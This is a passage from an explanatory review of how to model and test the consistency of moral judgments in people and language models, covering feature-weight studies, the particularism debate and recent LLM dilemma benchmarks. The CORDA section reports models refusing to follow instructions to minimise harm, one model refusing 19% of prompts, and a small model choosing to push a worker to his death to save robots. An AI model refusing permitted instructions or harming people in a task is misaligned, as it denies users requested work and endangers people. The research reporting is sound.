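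Each of 450 people made 20 choices about which of two actions was "more ethical or understandable". The researchers fitted weights for each person to 19 of their choices, predicted the twentieth, and repeated this for every choice. For the 153 people who only made choices, predictions based on the ten features were 8.1 percentage points more accurate than predictions based on ten random directions in the embedding.

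The other participants also saw what the model had inferred from each choice, such as how much they valued privacy, and could correct these inferences. Accepting or removing them raised accuracy by 4.5 points, and adjusting their strength raised it by 2.3, compared with using the same people's choices alone. The corrections helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from.

People also preferred the summaries of their values that reflected their corrections, but this is poor evidence that the summaries were accurate. In a parallel study about films, participants who accepted or removed inferences strongly preferred the corrected summaries, even though the corrections did not improve the predictions at all.

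The 8.1-point gain shows that the features were relevant to people's choices, but not how much people differed. If nearly everyone prefers actions with more moral integrity, a model fitted to one person's choices will give integrity a high weight and predict well by capturing that shared preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared models fitted to one person at a time, so they cannot separate shared preferences from individual values. A comparison with a model that used one set of weights for all participants could have separated the two.

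The website Clearer Thinking also fits a separate additive model to each person, using 15 moral features chosen in advance. For most people, about eight features were enough to predict their judgments of scenarios not used to fit the model, and those eight differed from person to person. People may care about different things, but chance can also determine which features a model selects when several overlap and each person provides limited data. Fitting the model separately to two halves of each person's answers would show whether it selects the same features both times.

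### Learning which contexts matter

Another approach lets a feature's weight differ between kinds of act. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 scenarios for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying for one's own benefit, stealing and illegal protest. They asked 101 people whether they blamed the act, supported it or were neutral. About 17 people judged each scenario.

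Their method works separately on each act:

1. It groups scenarios that received similar proportions of blame, neutrality and support.
2. A language model describes what the scenarios in each group have in common, as a list of features that are either present or absent.
3. The method learns weights that predict from these features which group a scenario belongs to.
4. It predicts the most common judgment in that group.

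The predictions matched the majority's judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when the researchers asked the same language models directly for a judgment. With three possible answers, random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the direct answers were no better than chance. Only 17 people judged each scenario, so the majority's judgment is itself uncertain.

Language models can also misdescribe a case. One scenario reads "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." The extracted features include "armed attacker", although the scenario mentions no weapon. A person who read the stranger as harmless would be judging a different case from the one the features describe, and no choice of weights could correct this. Morlat and colleagues attribute much of the variation in their results to the quality of the extracted features.

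The method learns each act's weights separately, so a feature like explicit consent can count heavily in euthanasia without affecting predictions about theft. But this means the method also cannot use judgments of euthanasia to predict how people will judge theft.

### New combinations or new situations?

*Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) applied Kim and colleagues' method to data from outside the Moral Machine. The first test used a virtual-reality driving study in which 201 people steered a car towards one of two obstacles, such as a boy or an old man. The model predicted 82% of choices correctly. Weakening the assumption that people are close to the group's average improved the model, which suggests that the original version underestimated how much people differ.

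Sivill also combined each person's weights with how much they agreed with general statements, such as that people should protect themselves before others. Accuracy rose to 85.5%, though it varied considerably with how the data were split. Bostyn and colleagues found that people's stated principles hardly predicted their judgments of trolley cases. The results may differ because Sivill's statements were about the features that people then had to choose between, while people can apply a principle about harm as a means only if they recognise that feature in the story.

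Sivill then applied the method to 20 varied dilemmas, ranging from coma patients to bear attacks. Sivill presents this as transfer to a new domain, but designed new features for these dilemmas and fitted new weights to the answers of a different group of people. Accuracy increased with the number of features up to seven and then fell, and fitting failed with eleven. Twenty dilemmas provide little evidence about eleven features if most of the features occur in only a few dilemmas.

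| Work | Whose answers the model predicts | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Individuals' | New combinations of characters in the same traffic setting |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Everyone's, with one set of weights | Further answers in the same traffic setting |
| Sivill, driving simulator | Individuals' | Further choices in the same simulator |
| Sivill, varied dilemmas | Individuals' | Further answers from the same set of 20 dilemmas |
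| Clearer Thinking | Individuals' | New scenarios described by the same 15 features |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Individuals' | Different everyday stories from the same collection |
| Morlat and colleagues | The majority's | Different circumstances for the same six acts |

Clearer Thinking and Wojtowicz and colleagues come closest to testing new situations, because their stories vary and the same features have to apply to all of them. A choice about a family secret can help predict a choice about a colleague at work. But none of these studies learned a person's weights from one kind of problem, such as traffic accidents, and used them unchanged to predict that person's choices in another, such as kidney allocation.

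Such a test would first have to establish what the weights mean. David's strong objection to saving people who cross on red might come from respect for the law, or from a belief that people who take a risk should bear the consequences. Everyone who crosses on red both breaks the law and takes a risk, so the two explanations predict the same choices in the traffic dilemmas, and more choices of that kind would not show which is right. The explanations predict different choices when David has to choose between kidney patients. If he cares about the law, he might give lower priority to a patient with a criminal record, and if he cares about risk, to one who ruined their own kidneys by ignoring medical advice.

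## Must a feature count the same way in every case?

An additive model gives David's objection to saving people who cross on red the same weight whatever else is at stake. But some moral philosophers think a feature that counts against an act in one case can be irrelevant in another, or even count in favour. If they are right, someone can give a feature great weight in one case and none in the next without being inconsistent.

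### What treating like cases alike requires

The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave a precise form to the old principle that we should judge like cases alike. He called it universalizability. He argued that people contradict themselves if they judge two situations differently while admitting that both have the same universal properties. These are properties we can describe without naming particular individuals, such as "the victim is the driver's sister" but not "the victim is Anna". A driver who says "I ought to save my sister first" must therefore accept that any other driver in the same position ought to save theirs first. Hare thought this followed from the meaning of "ought", so he regarded violating the principle as a logical mistake.

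Universalizability rules out very little until we decide which differences matter, because no two real situations are exactly alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of a person who lies to strangers but not to friends. This is inconsistent if the person's principle is "don't lie", but not if it is "don't lie to your friends". Someone who objects that the second principle is unfair to strangers is objecting to partiality, not inconsistency.

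Philosophers also disagree about what people must be able to say when they judge two similar cases differently. On a strict view, they must give a principle that separates the cases and applies to all others like them. On a more relaxed view, they need only give a reason. On the most permissive view, a relevant difference must exist, but they need not know what it is.

Jonathan Dancy, a critic of moral principles, took Hare to imply that a feature that counts for or against an act in one case must count the same way in every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that other philosophers dispute this reading. Universalizability, as stated above, applies to whole situations. Someone can consistently think that pleasure makes one act better and another worse, as long as they would say the same about anyone else in those two situations.

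### When pleasure counts against an act

Dancy's view is called the holism of reasons. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a handout for a Harvard seminar, states it in its strongest form. In this form, any non-moral property that gives a reason for or against an act in one possible situation gives the opposite reason, or no reason at all, in another.

In one of Dancy's examples, a boy called Little Joe squashes worms in the rain for fun. Enjoyment is usually a reason to do something, but Dancy thinks that Joe's enjoyment is a reason against squashing the worms. This is a stronger claim than saying that the harm to the worms outweighs the fun. The table below compares squashing worms with jumping in puddles, using invented values.

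| | Joe doesn't enjoy it | Joe enjoys it | Effect of enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping in puddles | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Squashing worms, if enjoyment always counts in favour | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| Squashing worms, if enjoyment counts for nothing here | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Squashing worms, if enjoyment counts against it here | −3 | −5 | −2 |

Joe's act is wrong in all three worm rows, so asking people whether it was wrong would not show which row they accept. We would also have to ask about a boy who squashed the worms without enjoying it.

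Some philosophers reject Dancy's judgment of the case. A utilitarian who values only pleasure and the absence of pain can say that Joe's fun makes the act slightly less bad, and that we recoil because his fun reveals something unpleasant about him. This reply distinguishes judging an act from judging the person, a distinction that survey questions often fail to make.

Dancy also argues from reasons for belief. If something looks red to us, we normally have a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose we know that a drug has swapped red and blue in our vision. The same appearance is then a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy finds it incredible that moral reasons should follow a different logic. According to the handout, some epistemologists would reject this account of the example. They would say that the red appearance is still a reason to believe that the thing is red, but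 that our knowledge of the drug outweighs it.

Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, describes a more cautious position, weak particularism, in which some features count for an action in one case and against it in another, while other features always count the same way. Dancy himself later allowed that some reasons might never vary, but he thought this would be because of their content, not because they are reasons.

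### Comparing two cases that differ in one feature

Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. James Rachels made the best-known comparison in 1975. In it, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Most people struggle to see a moral difference between the two men. Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that when a killing is worse, other factors must explain why.

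In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objects to Rachels's step from this pair of cases to all others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that Rachels has to assume that if a feature ever matters, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that feature. Kagan traces this to the further assumption that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate effects of its features.

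Kagan offers two objections to that assumption. Someone could describe another pair of cases, also differing only in killing and letting die, in which the killing seems far worse. If one pair could settle the matter for all cases, the two pairs together would prove that killing both is and is not worse than letting die. The same contradiction arises with Joe. We would conclude that enjoyment improves an act if we compared him in the puddles with and without enjoyment, but we would conclude the reverse if we made the same comparison in the case with the worms and agreed with Dancy.

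Kagan also asks why features should add up, when they might multiply or combine in some other way. If two features multiply, doubling the first doubles the total when the second is 3, but changes nothing when the second is 0. Someone who compared only cases where the second is 0 would wrongly conclude that the first never matters.

Frances Kamm defends a principle of contextual interaction, under which the same property can have different moral effects in different situations. Given Kagan's objection, we can't infer that a feature never matters because it made no difference in one pair of cases, and given Kamm's principle, we also can't infer that it always matters because it made a difference in one pair. A well-matched pair can still show that a feature matters in at least one situation, as Greene and colleagues showed for personal force in the footbridge and speedboat cases.

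The bathtub cases may have a less radical explanation. Scott Hill points out that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith had no chance to let him die. In Hill's example, a man finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him anyway, which seems worse than what either Smith or Jones did. Hill's *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* concludes that at least one of the conflicting intuitions must be mistaken. Warren Quinn thinks Rachels asked the wrong question. On Quinn's view, killing is harder to justify than letting die, but an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally bad. Similarly, the police need less justification than a neighbour to enter someone's home, but an unjustified break-in by the police is no better than one by a neighbour.

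A feature can also have a fixed weight even if it decides the verdict in only some cases. Most people accept diverting a trolley from five people to one. Kamm asks about diverting it from five people to five others, which seems clearly wrong. An additive model can explain both answers. If each life counts for 1 and doing harm subtracts 2, diverting the trolley scores 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 in the first case and 5 − 5 − 2 = −2 in the second. Doing harm has the same weight in both cases, but it decides the verdict only when the two groups are the same size.

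### Was the feature described too coarsely?

Perhaps Dancy's example works only because "pleasure" is too broad. If we divide it into harmless pleasure and pleasure in harming something, the first can always count in favour of an act and the second always against. Joe's pleasure in the puddles is the first kind and his pleasure in squashing the worms is the second, so neither has to count for an act in one case and against it in another. Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and others have proposed "whole" reasons of this kind, which include all the circumstances they depend on.

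Dancy replies that this confuses a reason with the conditions that allow it to be a reason, which he calls enablers. The fun of jumping in puddles is a reason to do it, and the fact that it hurts nobody only allows the fun to count as one. Dancy also warns that the description will keep growing. A promise gives a reason to act unless the act is immoral, or someone extracted the promise by threats, and so on. According to the seminar handout, the list is probably not that long, since it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions in any of Dancy's cases.

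Even if the list is short, the more circumstances a reason includes, the fewer cases share it. A description so detailed that it fits only Joe on one afternoon would never be wrong about him, but we couldn't use it to work out what he should do tomorrow.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows how little it can mean to say that values add up. If we can choose the parts freely, we can express almost any set of values as a sum. Joe's four situations, with enjoyment counting against squashing worms, have the values 0, 2, −3 and −5. We can reproduce these by giving values to four odd statements, each of which rules out one situation:

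| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| Joe is not jumping in puddles without enjoyment | −2 |
| Joe is not jumping in puddles with enjoyment | −4 |
| Joe is not squashing worms without enjoyment | 1 |
| Joe is not squashing worms with enjoyment | 3 |

When Joe happily squashes worms, the first three statements are true, and their values add up to −5. When he happily jumps in puddles, the other three are true, and their values add up to −2 + 1 + 3 = 2. The values also give the right totals for the remaining two situations. But nobody values these statements for their own sake, and they don't help with a new situation, such as Joe enjoying a fight.

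A researcher who adds a new feature after every wrong prediction can always describe a person's past choices with fixed weights. To find out whether the person's judgments really depend on "pleasure in harming something", the researcher has to fix that feature's weight and then test whether it predicts the person's judgments of other harms.

### Features with a default direction

Holism seems to imply that no feature is more closely connected with right and wrong than any other. Margaret Little, another particularist, writes that even the colour of someone's shoelaces could matter morally in a rich enough story. But causing pain is more closely connected with wrongness than shoelace colour is, and a theory of moral reasons should be able to explain why.

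Dancy concedes that some reasons "arrive switched on, though they may be switched off" by the circumstances, while others need the right circumstances to switch them on. On this view, pleasure is by default a reason in favour of an act, as when Joe jumps in puddles. We need a special explanation only for cases where it doesn't count in favour, such as that of the worms.

McKeever and Ridge argue in *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007) that there is no real distinction between reasons that count by default and reasons that something else must turn on. We could say that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless the pleasure is sadistic, so sadism turns the reason off, or that it counts only if it is not sadistic, so the absence of sadism turns the reason on. Both describe the same view, so nothing about pleasure itself determines whether it counts by default.

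Little and Mark Lance describe defaults differently. They argue that we can understand why lying is usually wrong without knowing about the board game Diplomacy, but to understand why lying is acceptable in the game, we have to know that the players have agreed to suspend a rule that usually applies. McKeever and Ridge find this condition interesting but too easy to satisfy, because to understand why any feature fails to count in one case, we need some idea of how it could count in another, and this is as true of shoelace colour as of lying.

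McKeever and Ridge do accept a practical version of the distinction, which may hold only in circumstances like ours. That version is enough for predicting Joe's judgments. If he has approved of nearly every harmless pleasure we have asked him about, we can expect him to approve of the next one. This expectation is least reliable in unusual circumstances, and moral dilemmas are often designed to be unusual.

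### Principles that include their exceptions

Crisp and Hooker include the exceptions in the description of the reason itself. McKeever and Ridge let the same reason count for or against an act, and put the exceptions in a principle that specifies when it does each. For Joe, the principle might be that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in harming something, in which case it counts against. McKeever and Ridge therefore agree with Dancy that the same feature can count either way, but their principle is still general, so Joe could learn it and apply it to new cases.

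Immanuel Kant, whose ethics is a standard example of a principled theory, arguably held a view of this kind. On one reading, he thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when pursuing it is compatible with the moral law. Holism about reasons therefore doesn't show that morality has no principles. Dancy replies that any such principles would be "cosmic accidents" if holism is true. His opponents answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good is just being non-malicious pleasure, for example, the exception for Joe's kind of pleasure is not an accident.

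Crisp also suggests that the virtues count the same way in every case. Joe's pleasure would count differently in different cases, but the cruelty of an act would always count against it. Dancy doubts that even virtues always count the same way. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but he thinks that this is no reason to do it. Rebecca Stangl argues that a virtue can count for an act in one case and against it in another, but that vices always count against an act, so we could still condemn Joe's cruelty without knowing anything more about the situation.

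Dancy's most radical claim is that no finite rule specifies when a feature gives a reason or how reasons combine into a verdict. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) argues that this leaves particularists without a coherent idea of a reason. If we cannot say how Joe's pleasure would affect the verdict in combination with anything else, it is unclear what we mean by saying it "counts against" squashing the worms.

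The philosophers who defend principles with exceptions have not shown that ordinary people follow such principles. McKeever and Ridge argue that someone who reliably judges new cases well must be sensitive to a finite set of reasons and exceptions, perhaps without being able to state them. Others think good judgment is a skill that works across many cases but can fail in completely unfamiliar ones. Either view could describe a person whose judgments look orderly in every case a researcher has tried.

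### Three explanations for different answers

In this invented example, Rosa thinks it is wrong for a seller to hide a fault in a bicycle to make an extra £20, but acceptable for a poker player to bluff to win £20. A researcher who records both acts as "deceives someone for £20" sees two similar cases with opposite answers. Rosa may be inconsistent. She may be weighing a feature the researcher left out, such as the players' agreement to allow bluffing. Or she may think the agreement stops deception from counting against the act at all.

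The table gives ratings that would fit the second and third explanations, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

| | Agreement has its own fixed weight | Agreement stops deception from counting |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sale | 6 | 6 |
| Deceptive sale | 3 | 3 |
| Honest play at poker | 9 | 6 |
| Bluff at poker | 6 | 6 |

In the first column of ratings, deception always costs three points and an agreement always adds three. In the second, deception costs three points only when there is no agreement. Rosa's ratings of the deceptive sale and the bluff are the same in both columns, so asking her about those two cases repeatedly would not help. The researcher has to ask about honest play, where the ratings differ. It would be better still to describe a poker game in which the players have agreed not to bluff, because this changes the agreement without also changing the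 setting from a sale to a card game.

A third possibility is that deception counts *in favour* of a move at poker. Dancy says this about Contraband, a game that is no fun unless people lie. McKeever and Ridge reply that the reason to tell a particular lie is that it helps the player win or makes the game more enjoyable. To test which view Rosa holds, the researcher could describe an honest move and a bluff that are equally profitable and entertaining. If she still prefers the bluff, she seems to count deception itself in its favour.

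A rating scale can make fixed weights look like dependence on context. If Rosa never rates anything above 6, she will give honest play at poker a 6 even if she thinks much better of it than of an honest sale. A reversed ranking is stronger evidence that context matters. If Rosa thinks that enjoyment makes jumping in puddles better and squashing worms worse, no stretching or squeezing of the scale can make enjoyment count in the same direction in both cases. But the reversal doesn't show whether she is treating pleasure differently or has two separate concerns, harmless pleasure and pleasure in harm. To find out, the researcher must check whether one fixed weight predicts her judgments of other harmful pleasures, such as mocking a rival or watching a cruel sport.

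Showing that Rosa is inconsistent requires a different kind of evidence. If her answers to each case change from week to week, the difference between her answers to the two cases may be due to chance. Even stable answers don't show that she is consistent, since she might always be lenient towards poker players because she plays poker herself. The researcher could therefore change who benefits from the deception, or make Rosa the one who loses the £20. If her verdict changes and she can't name a difference that she is willing to apply to everyone, she fails Hare's test.

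Rosa should also see the two cases side by side and have a chance to revise her answers, but only after judging them separately, since the first judgment may influence the second. If she withdraws one, she was inconsistent by her own standards. If she defends both by pointing to the players' agreement, her explanation still needs testing, because people's stated principles can be a poor guide to their judgments. If the explanation is right, she will condemn a bluff in a game whose players have agreed not to bluff, and accept a seller's false claim if the buyer has agreed to a game of deception.

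Someone whose reasons depend on context can still be predictable. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles* contrasts Gerry, who is predictable because he accepts a set of principles, with Patty, who is predictable because she reliably recognises the relevant reasons. Dancy thinks experience of other cases tells us what to look for, since a feature that mattered there might well matter here. A researcher can use Patty's earlier answers in the same way, but to predict her judgment of a new case, the researcher also needs to know what else she would notice in it.

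## Do language models judge similar dilemmas alike?

Some of these questions are easier to study in language models than in people. A researcher can give a model the same dilemma thousands of times, each time in a new conversation. Because the model has no memory of its earlier answers, judging one case cannot affect its judgment of the next. However, details that few people would care about, such as which option comes first, can change a model's answer.

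Researchers have reworded questions about the same case, changed details that may matter morally, and compared different cases that share a feature. A consistent model should give the same answer when only the wording changes, but a different answer may be right when the case itself changes.

### The same dilemma in different words

A model that answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?", but models often give the same answer to both. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) studied this using about 1.35 million answers from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models to questions about 20 dilemmas. Each dilemma sets a moral rule against an act or omission that would do more good overall.

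Let *p*₊ be the chance that a model favours the greater good when "yes" expresses that view, and *p*₋ the chance when "no" expresses it. Two numbers then separate the model's view from the effect of the wording:

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

Suppose a model answers no to each question 90% of the time. Then *p*₊ is 0.1 and *p*₋ is 0.9, so *z* is 0 and *b* is −0.8. The model's answers show no overall preference, but a researcher who asked only "Do you approve?" would conclude that it strongly opposes the sacrifice.

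The bias in this comparison could reflect a tendency to choose the word "no", to choose the last option, or to reject whatever the question proposes. To separate these, Huang also reversed the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had the largest bias, at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and bias towards the last option for −0.21.

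GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased, at −0.08. With neutral labels, however, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, saying it approved when asked about approving and opposed when asked about opposing. This tendency measured 0.42, but it fell to 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb. The measured size of a bias therefore depends on how the researcher rewords the question.

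Repeating a question exactly does not reveal these problems. Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer to identical questions 98.8% of the time after two weeks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5% of the time after four weeks. Both models answer "no" so often that their answers can't vary much. GPT-5.6-Luna repeated its answer 85.6% of the time. Consistency over time is therefore weak evidence that a model has a moral view, since a model that always answers "no" would also be consistent.

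The wording matters most when a model is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic function σ, like the one in feature-weight models:

*p*± = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*)

Here θ is the model's view of the dilemma, from −1 to 1, which Huang estimated by having the model rate each option on numerical scales. *m* is how strongly the wording sways the model's choices, and *s* is how gradually those choices change as its view changes. For Haiku 4.5 and the words "yes" and "no", *m* is about −0.42 and *s* about 0.38. If the model's ratings are evenly balanced, the formula predicts that it will favour the greater good 25% of the time when "yes" stands for that option and 75% when "no" does. If its ratings clearly favour the greater good, at θ = 0.7, the formula predicts 68% and 95%. The kidney studies found that people also waver most when the decision is close, but their departures from their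 usual choice need not all go in one direction.

Despite these biases, the models seem to have fairly stable views of particular dilemmas. Their ratings changed much less with wording than their yes-or-no answers did. In a further test, 21 of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting stated their decisions in free text, which two other models then classified. The classifications agreed in 99.3% of cases and had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. Reasoning before answering removed most of Sonnet 4.5's bias, but some biases in other models remained.

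### A bias that carries over to new stories

Huang then tested whether the fitted values of *m* and *s* could predict Haiku 4.5's bias in ten new dilemmas, five of which were new stories about AI. The predictions used the model's ratings of the new dilemmas, and Huang fixed them before looking at any of its yes-or-no answers.

| | Average bias in the original dilemmas | Predicted for the new ones | Observed |
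|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the word "no" | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Pull towards the last option | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The predicted averages were close, but assuming the old average would stay the same predicted the second pull better. Predictions for single stories were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39 between predicted and observed bias. Most of the accuracy therefore came from averaging over stories, as in Hartshorne and May's combined tests of honesty.

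The habit of answering that carried over here has nothing to do with morality. If a researcher asks only "Do you approve?" in thirty dilemmas and the model keeps answering no, the answers may look like a consistent principle against sacrifice. Adding more dilemmas in the same format would only make this mistaken conclusion look better supported.

### Adding a reason to break the rule

The contextual tests build on MoralChoice, a collection of dilemmas that Nino Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023 and tested on 28 language models. In the ambiguous dilemmas, a moral rule such as "do not kill" conflicts with a reason to break it. For example, a gang has taken hostages, and only killing its leader will save them. The models of the time were often close to evenly split.

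Newer models are more decisive and usually keep to the rule, as *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) found with 22 models. In at least half of the dilemmas, 19 of the models were less than 50% likely to choose to break the rule. Sauter and Schirmer rewrote 302 of the dilemmas in up to three ways and compared each model's answers to the original and the new version. They asked about every version 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options. A shift of 10 points means the model became 10 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

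| Variation | Example of the change | Average shift among people |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | The story states that breaking the rule would prevent more deaths | 8.3 points |
| Emotional | The story mentions the victims' terrified screams | 10.5 points |
| Relational | The hostages become "your family" | 12.2 points |

Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, most by 5 to 15 points. On average, the consequentialist variation had the largest effect and the relational one the smallest, the reverse of the order among people. Some models differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, responded most to the emotional and relational variations.

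Only the relational variation clearly changes the facts of the case. The other two are meant to draw attention to a benefit or to someone's suffering without changing the outcomes. If a model's original answer already reflected these, the added text should not change it, so part of the shift may be a response to emphasis. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant additions, so we can't tell how much adding any sentence at all would have changed the answers.

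The human figures come from a survey of 132 people, who each judged one version of 20 dilemmas. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. GPT-4o mini matched the survey on 65% of the originals, and the shifts in its judgments correlated with people's at 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the variation. OpenHermes, a smaller model, matched the survey on only 35%, but its shifts correlated with people's at 0.18 to 0.61. Correlations across 20 dilemmas are too imprecise to establish which model responds more like people, but they do show why testing models on fixed cases is not enough. In a 2026 roadmap for evaluating moral competence, Julia Haas and colleagues similarly ask researchers to study how models respond to the many moral and non-moral factors in a decision.

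Sauter and Schirmer also changed this sensitivity directly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it read the original and changed versions of each dilemma, then subtracted the original's list from the changed version's. They averaged these differences over 106 dilemmas, giving more weight to those in which the model had moved further towards breaking the rule. Adding the average to the model's activity made it more sensitive to the variation in 32 dilemmas not used in the calculation. Subtracting the average removed the variation's effect and could even reverse it. As a side effect, the model's scores on tests of other abilities fell by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

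The same direction worked across different stories, which suggests that the model represents the same kind of change similarly in each. But the weighting favoured dilemmas in which the model had become more inclined to break the rule, so the direction may partly represent "break the rule" rather than "the victim is a relative". Researchers could separate the two by adding the direction to dilemmas where a relative gives a reason to *keep* the rule.

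### Does the order of the models survive?

We could still predict a model's answers despite an average shift of 10 points if every model shifted by the same amount, like the four people in outcome A of the invented switch and footbridge example. Sauter and Schirmer tested whether models that keep more strictly to the rules are less affected by context. For each variation, they plotted the models' average scores after the change against their original scores and fitted a straight line. The slopes were close to 1, so strict models shifted about as much as lenient ones.

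A slope of 1 does not guarantee that the models keep their order. The correlation between the two sets of scores is

*r* = slope × (spread of original scores) / (spread of new scores)

where "spread" is the standard deviation. If the spread stays the same, a slope of 1 means a perfect correlation. If the new scores are 25% more spread out, the correlation is 0.8.

If every model shifts by 5 to 15 points in the same direction, two models that start more than 10 points apart cannot change places, but closer ones can. For example, a model that starts at 20% and shifts up by 15 points overtakes one that starts at 25% and shifts up by 5. The broad order of strict and lenient models therefore probably stays the same, but the order among models with similar scores may not.

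These scores are also averages over many dilemmas, and the stories are the same before and after the change, so we can't tell from them whether a model that is unusually willing to break a rule in one story is also unusually willing in another. We can roughly check this with the ratings Huang reports for 18 dilemmas. If we take one setting per model, with reasoning off where possible, ratings of two different dilemmas correlate across the ten models at 0.35 on average. The average falls to 0.12 without Gemini 3 Flash, which favours the greater good far more than the other models.

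Five of the stories come in two versions, one about acting and one about failing to act. Among the remaining nine models, ratings of the two versions correlate at 0.76 to 0.93 for four of the stories and at 0.15 for the fifth. A model's rank mostly carried over between versions of a story, but hardly at all from one story to the next. This result is rough because there are only nine models, five of them come from the same company, and a rating of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in different models.

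The models' rankings of the dilemmas agreed much more closely, as rankings by different groups of people do. On average, two sets of ratings from different models, or from different settings of one model, shared 67% of their variance.

### From the switch to the footbridge

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals and robots. In the switch case, all ten pulled the lever in over 90% of runs. In the footbridge case, nine declined to push in more than half of runs, even when instructed to put minimising harm to humans first.

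Whether this pattern is consistent depends on the principle:

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the number of people harmed | Pull | Push |
| Avoid direct physical harm first, then minimise the number harmed | Pull | Don't push |
| What most of the models did | Pull | Don't push |

The second principle fits both answers. The answers that nine of the ten models gave without instructions also fitted a ranking of this kind better than a purely utilitarian one across the whole set of dilemmas. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B.

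Singh and colleagues doubt that the models are applying a principle, and suggest that safety training has taught them to avoid answers that sound harmful. Their main evidence is that the models kept refusing when told to minimise harm, most often in cases that required throwing someone out of a lifeboat or taking a patient's organs. But a person with a firm principle against killing would also ignore such an instruction. The refusals show that the preference is hard to override, and either explanation could account for that.

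Some other answers were plainly mistakes. In one dilemma, Command-R 7B, one of the smaller models, had instructions to protect humans first and robots second. It chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, on the grounds that the robots could help rescue people later. The ten models made the wrong choice both with and without instructions in 14% to 27% of combinations of dilemma and ranking.

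The scoring treats a refusal to answer as a decision to do nothing. This matters for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which refused 19% of all prompts, so some of its apparent decisions to do nothing may be refusals to discuss the case. The trolley problem was also probably in every model's training data. The lifeboat and transplant cases only partly address this, because they are well known too. The largest model had 26 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so much larger models may behave differently.

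### Similar reasons, conflicting answers

Two studies seem to conflict on how consistent models are. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models reasoned in almost the same way about six different dilemmas. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons between answers about a single dilemma.

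Kasat and colleagues measured the kind of reason a model gives. They tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on dilemmas about trolleys, lifeboats, broken promises and stolen food, among others. Another language model sorted the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. It placed 86% of the answers in stages 5 and 6. The intraclass correlation across dilemmas, a measure of agreement between scores with a maximum of 1, was above 0.90 for every model. The average stage varied only from 5.28 for the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

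Nokhiz and colleagues compared the claims in answers from three smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, to prompts about four stories. For each story, they wrote three prompts reflecting deontology, three reflecting utilitarianism and three reflecting virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. They translated each model's answers into logical formulas and checked each pair from the same story and school for conflicts. Each cell in the table covers nine comparisons, three for each model.

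| | Lying to a mother with dementia | Funding libraries | Funding hospital care | Dismissing an employee | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 36 |

The 78% figure comes from the first cell, where the rate was 7 out of 9. Over the whole study, it was 19 out of 108, or 18%.

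Even this may be too high, because the prompts changed more than the wording. In the dementia story, a woman keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the shops. One prompt describes the lie as violating a duty to tell the truth, and ends with "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling the truth as putting a rule above protecting her, and ends with the same question. "This" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second, so a consistent model should give opposite answers.

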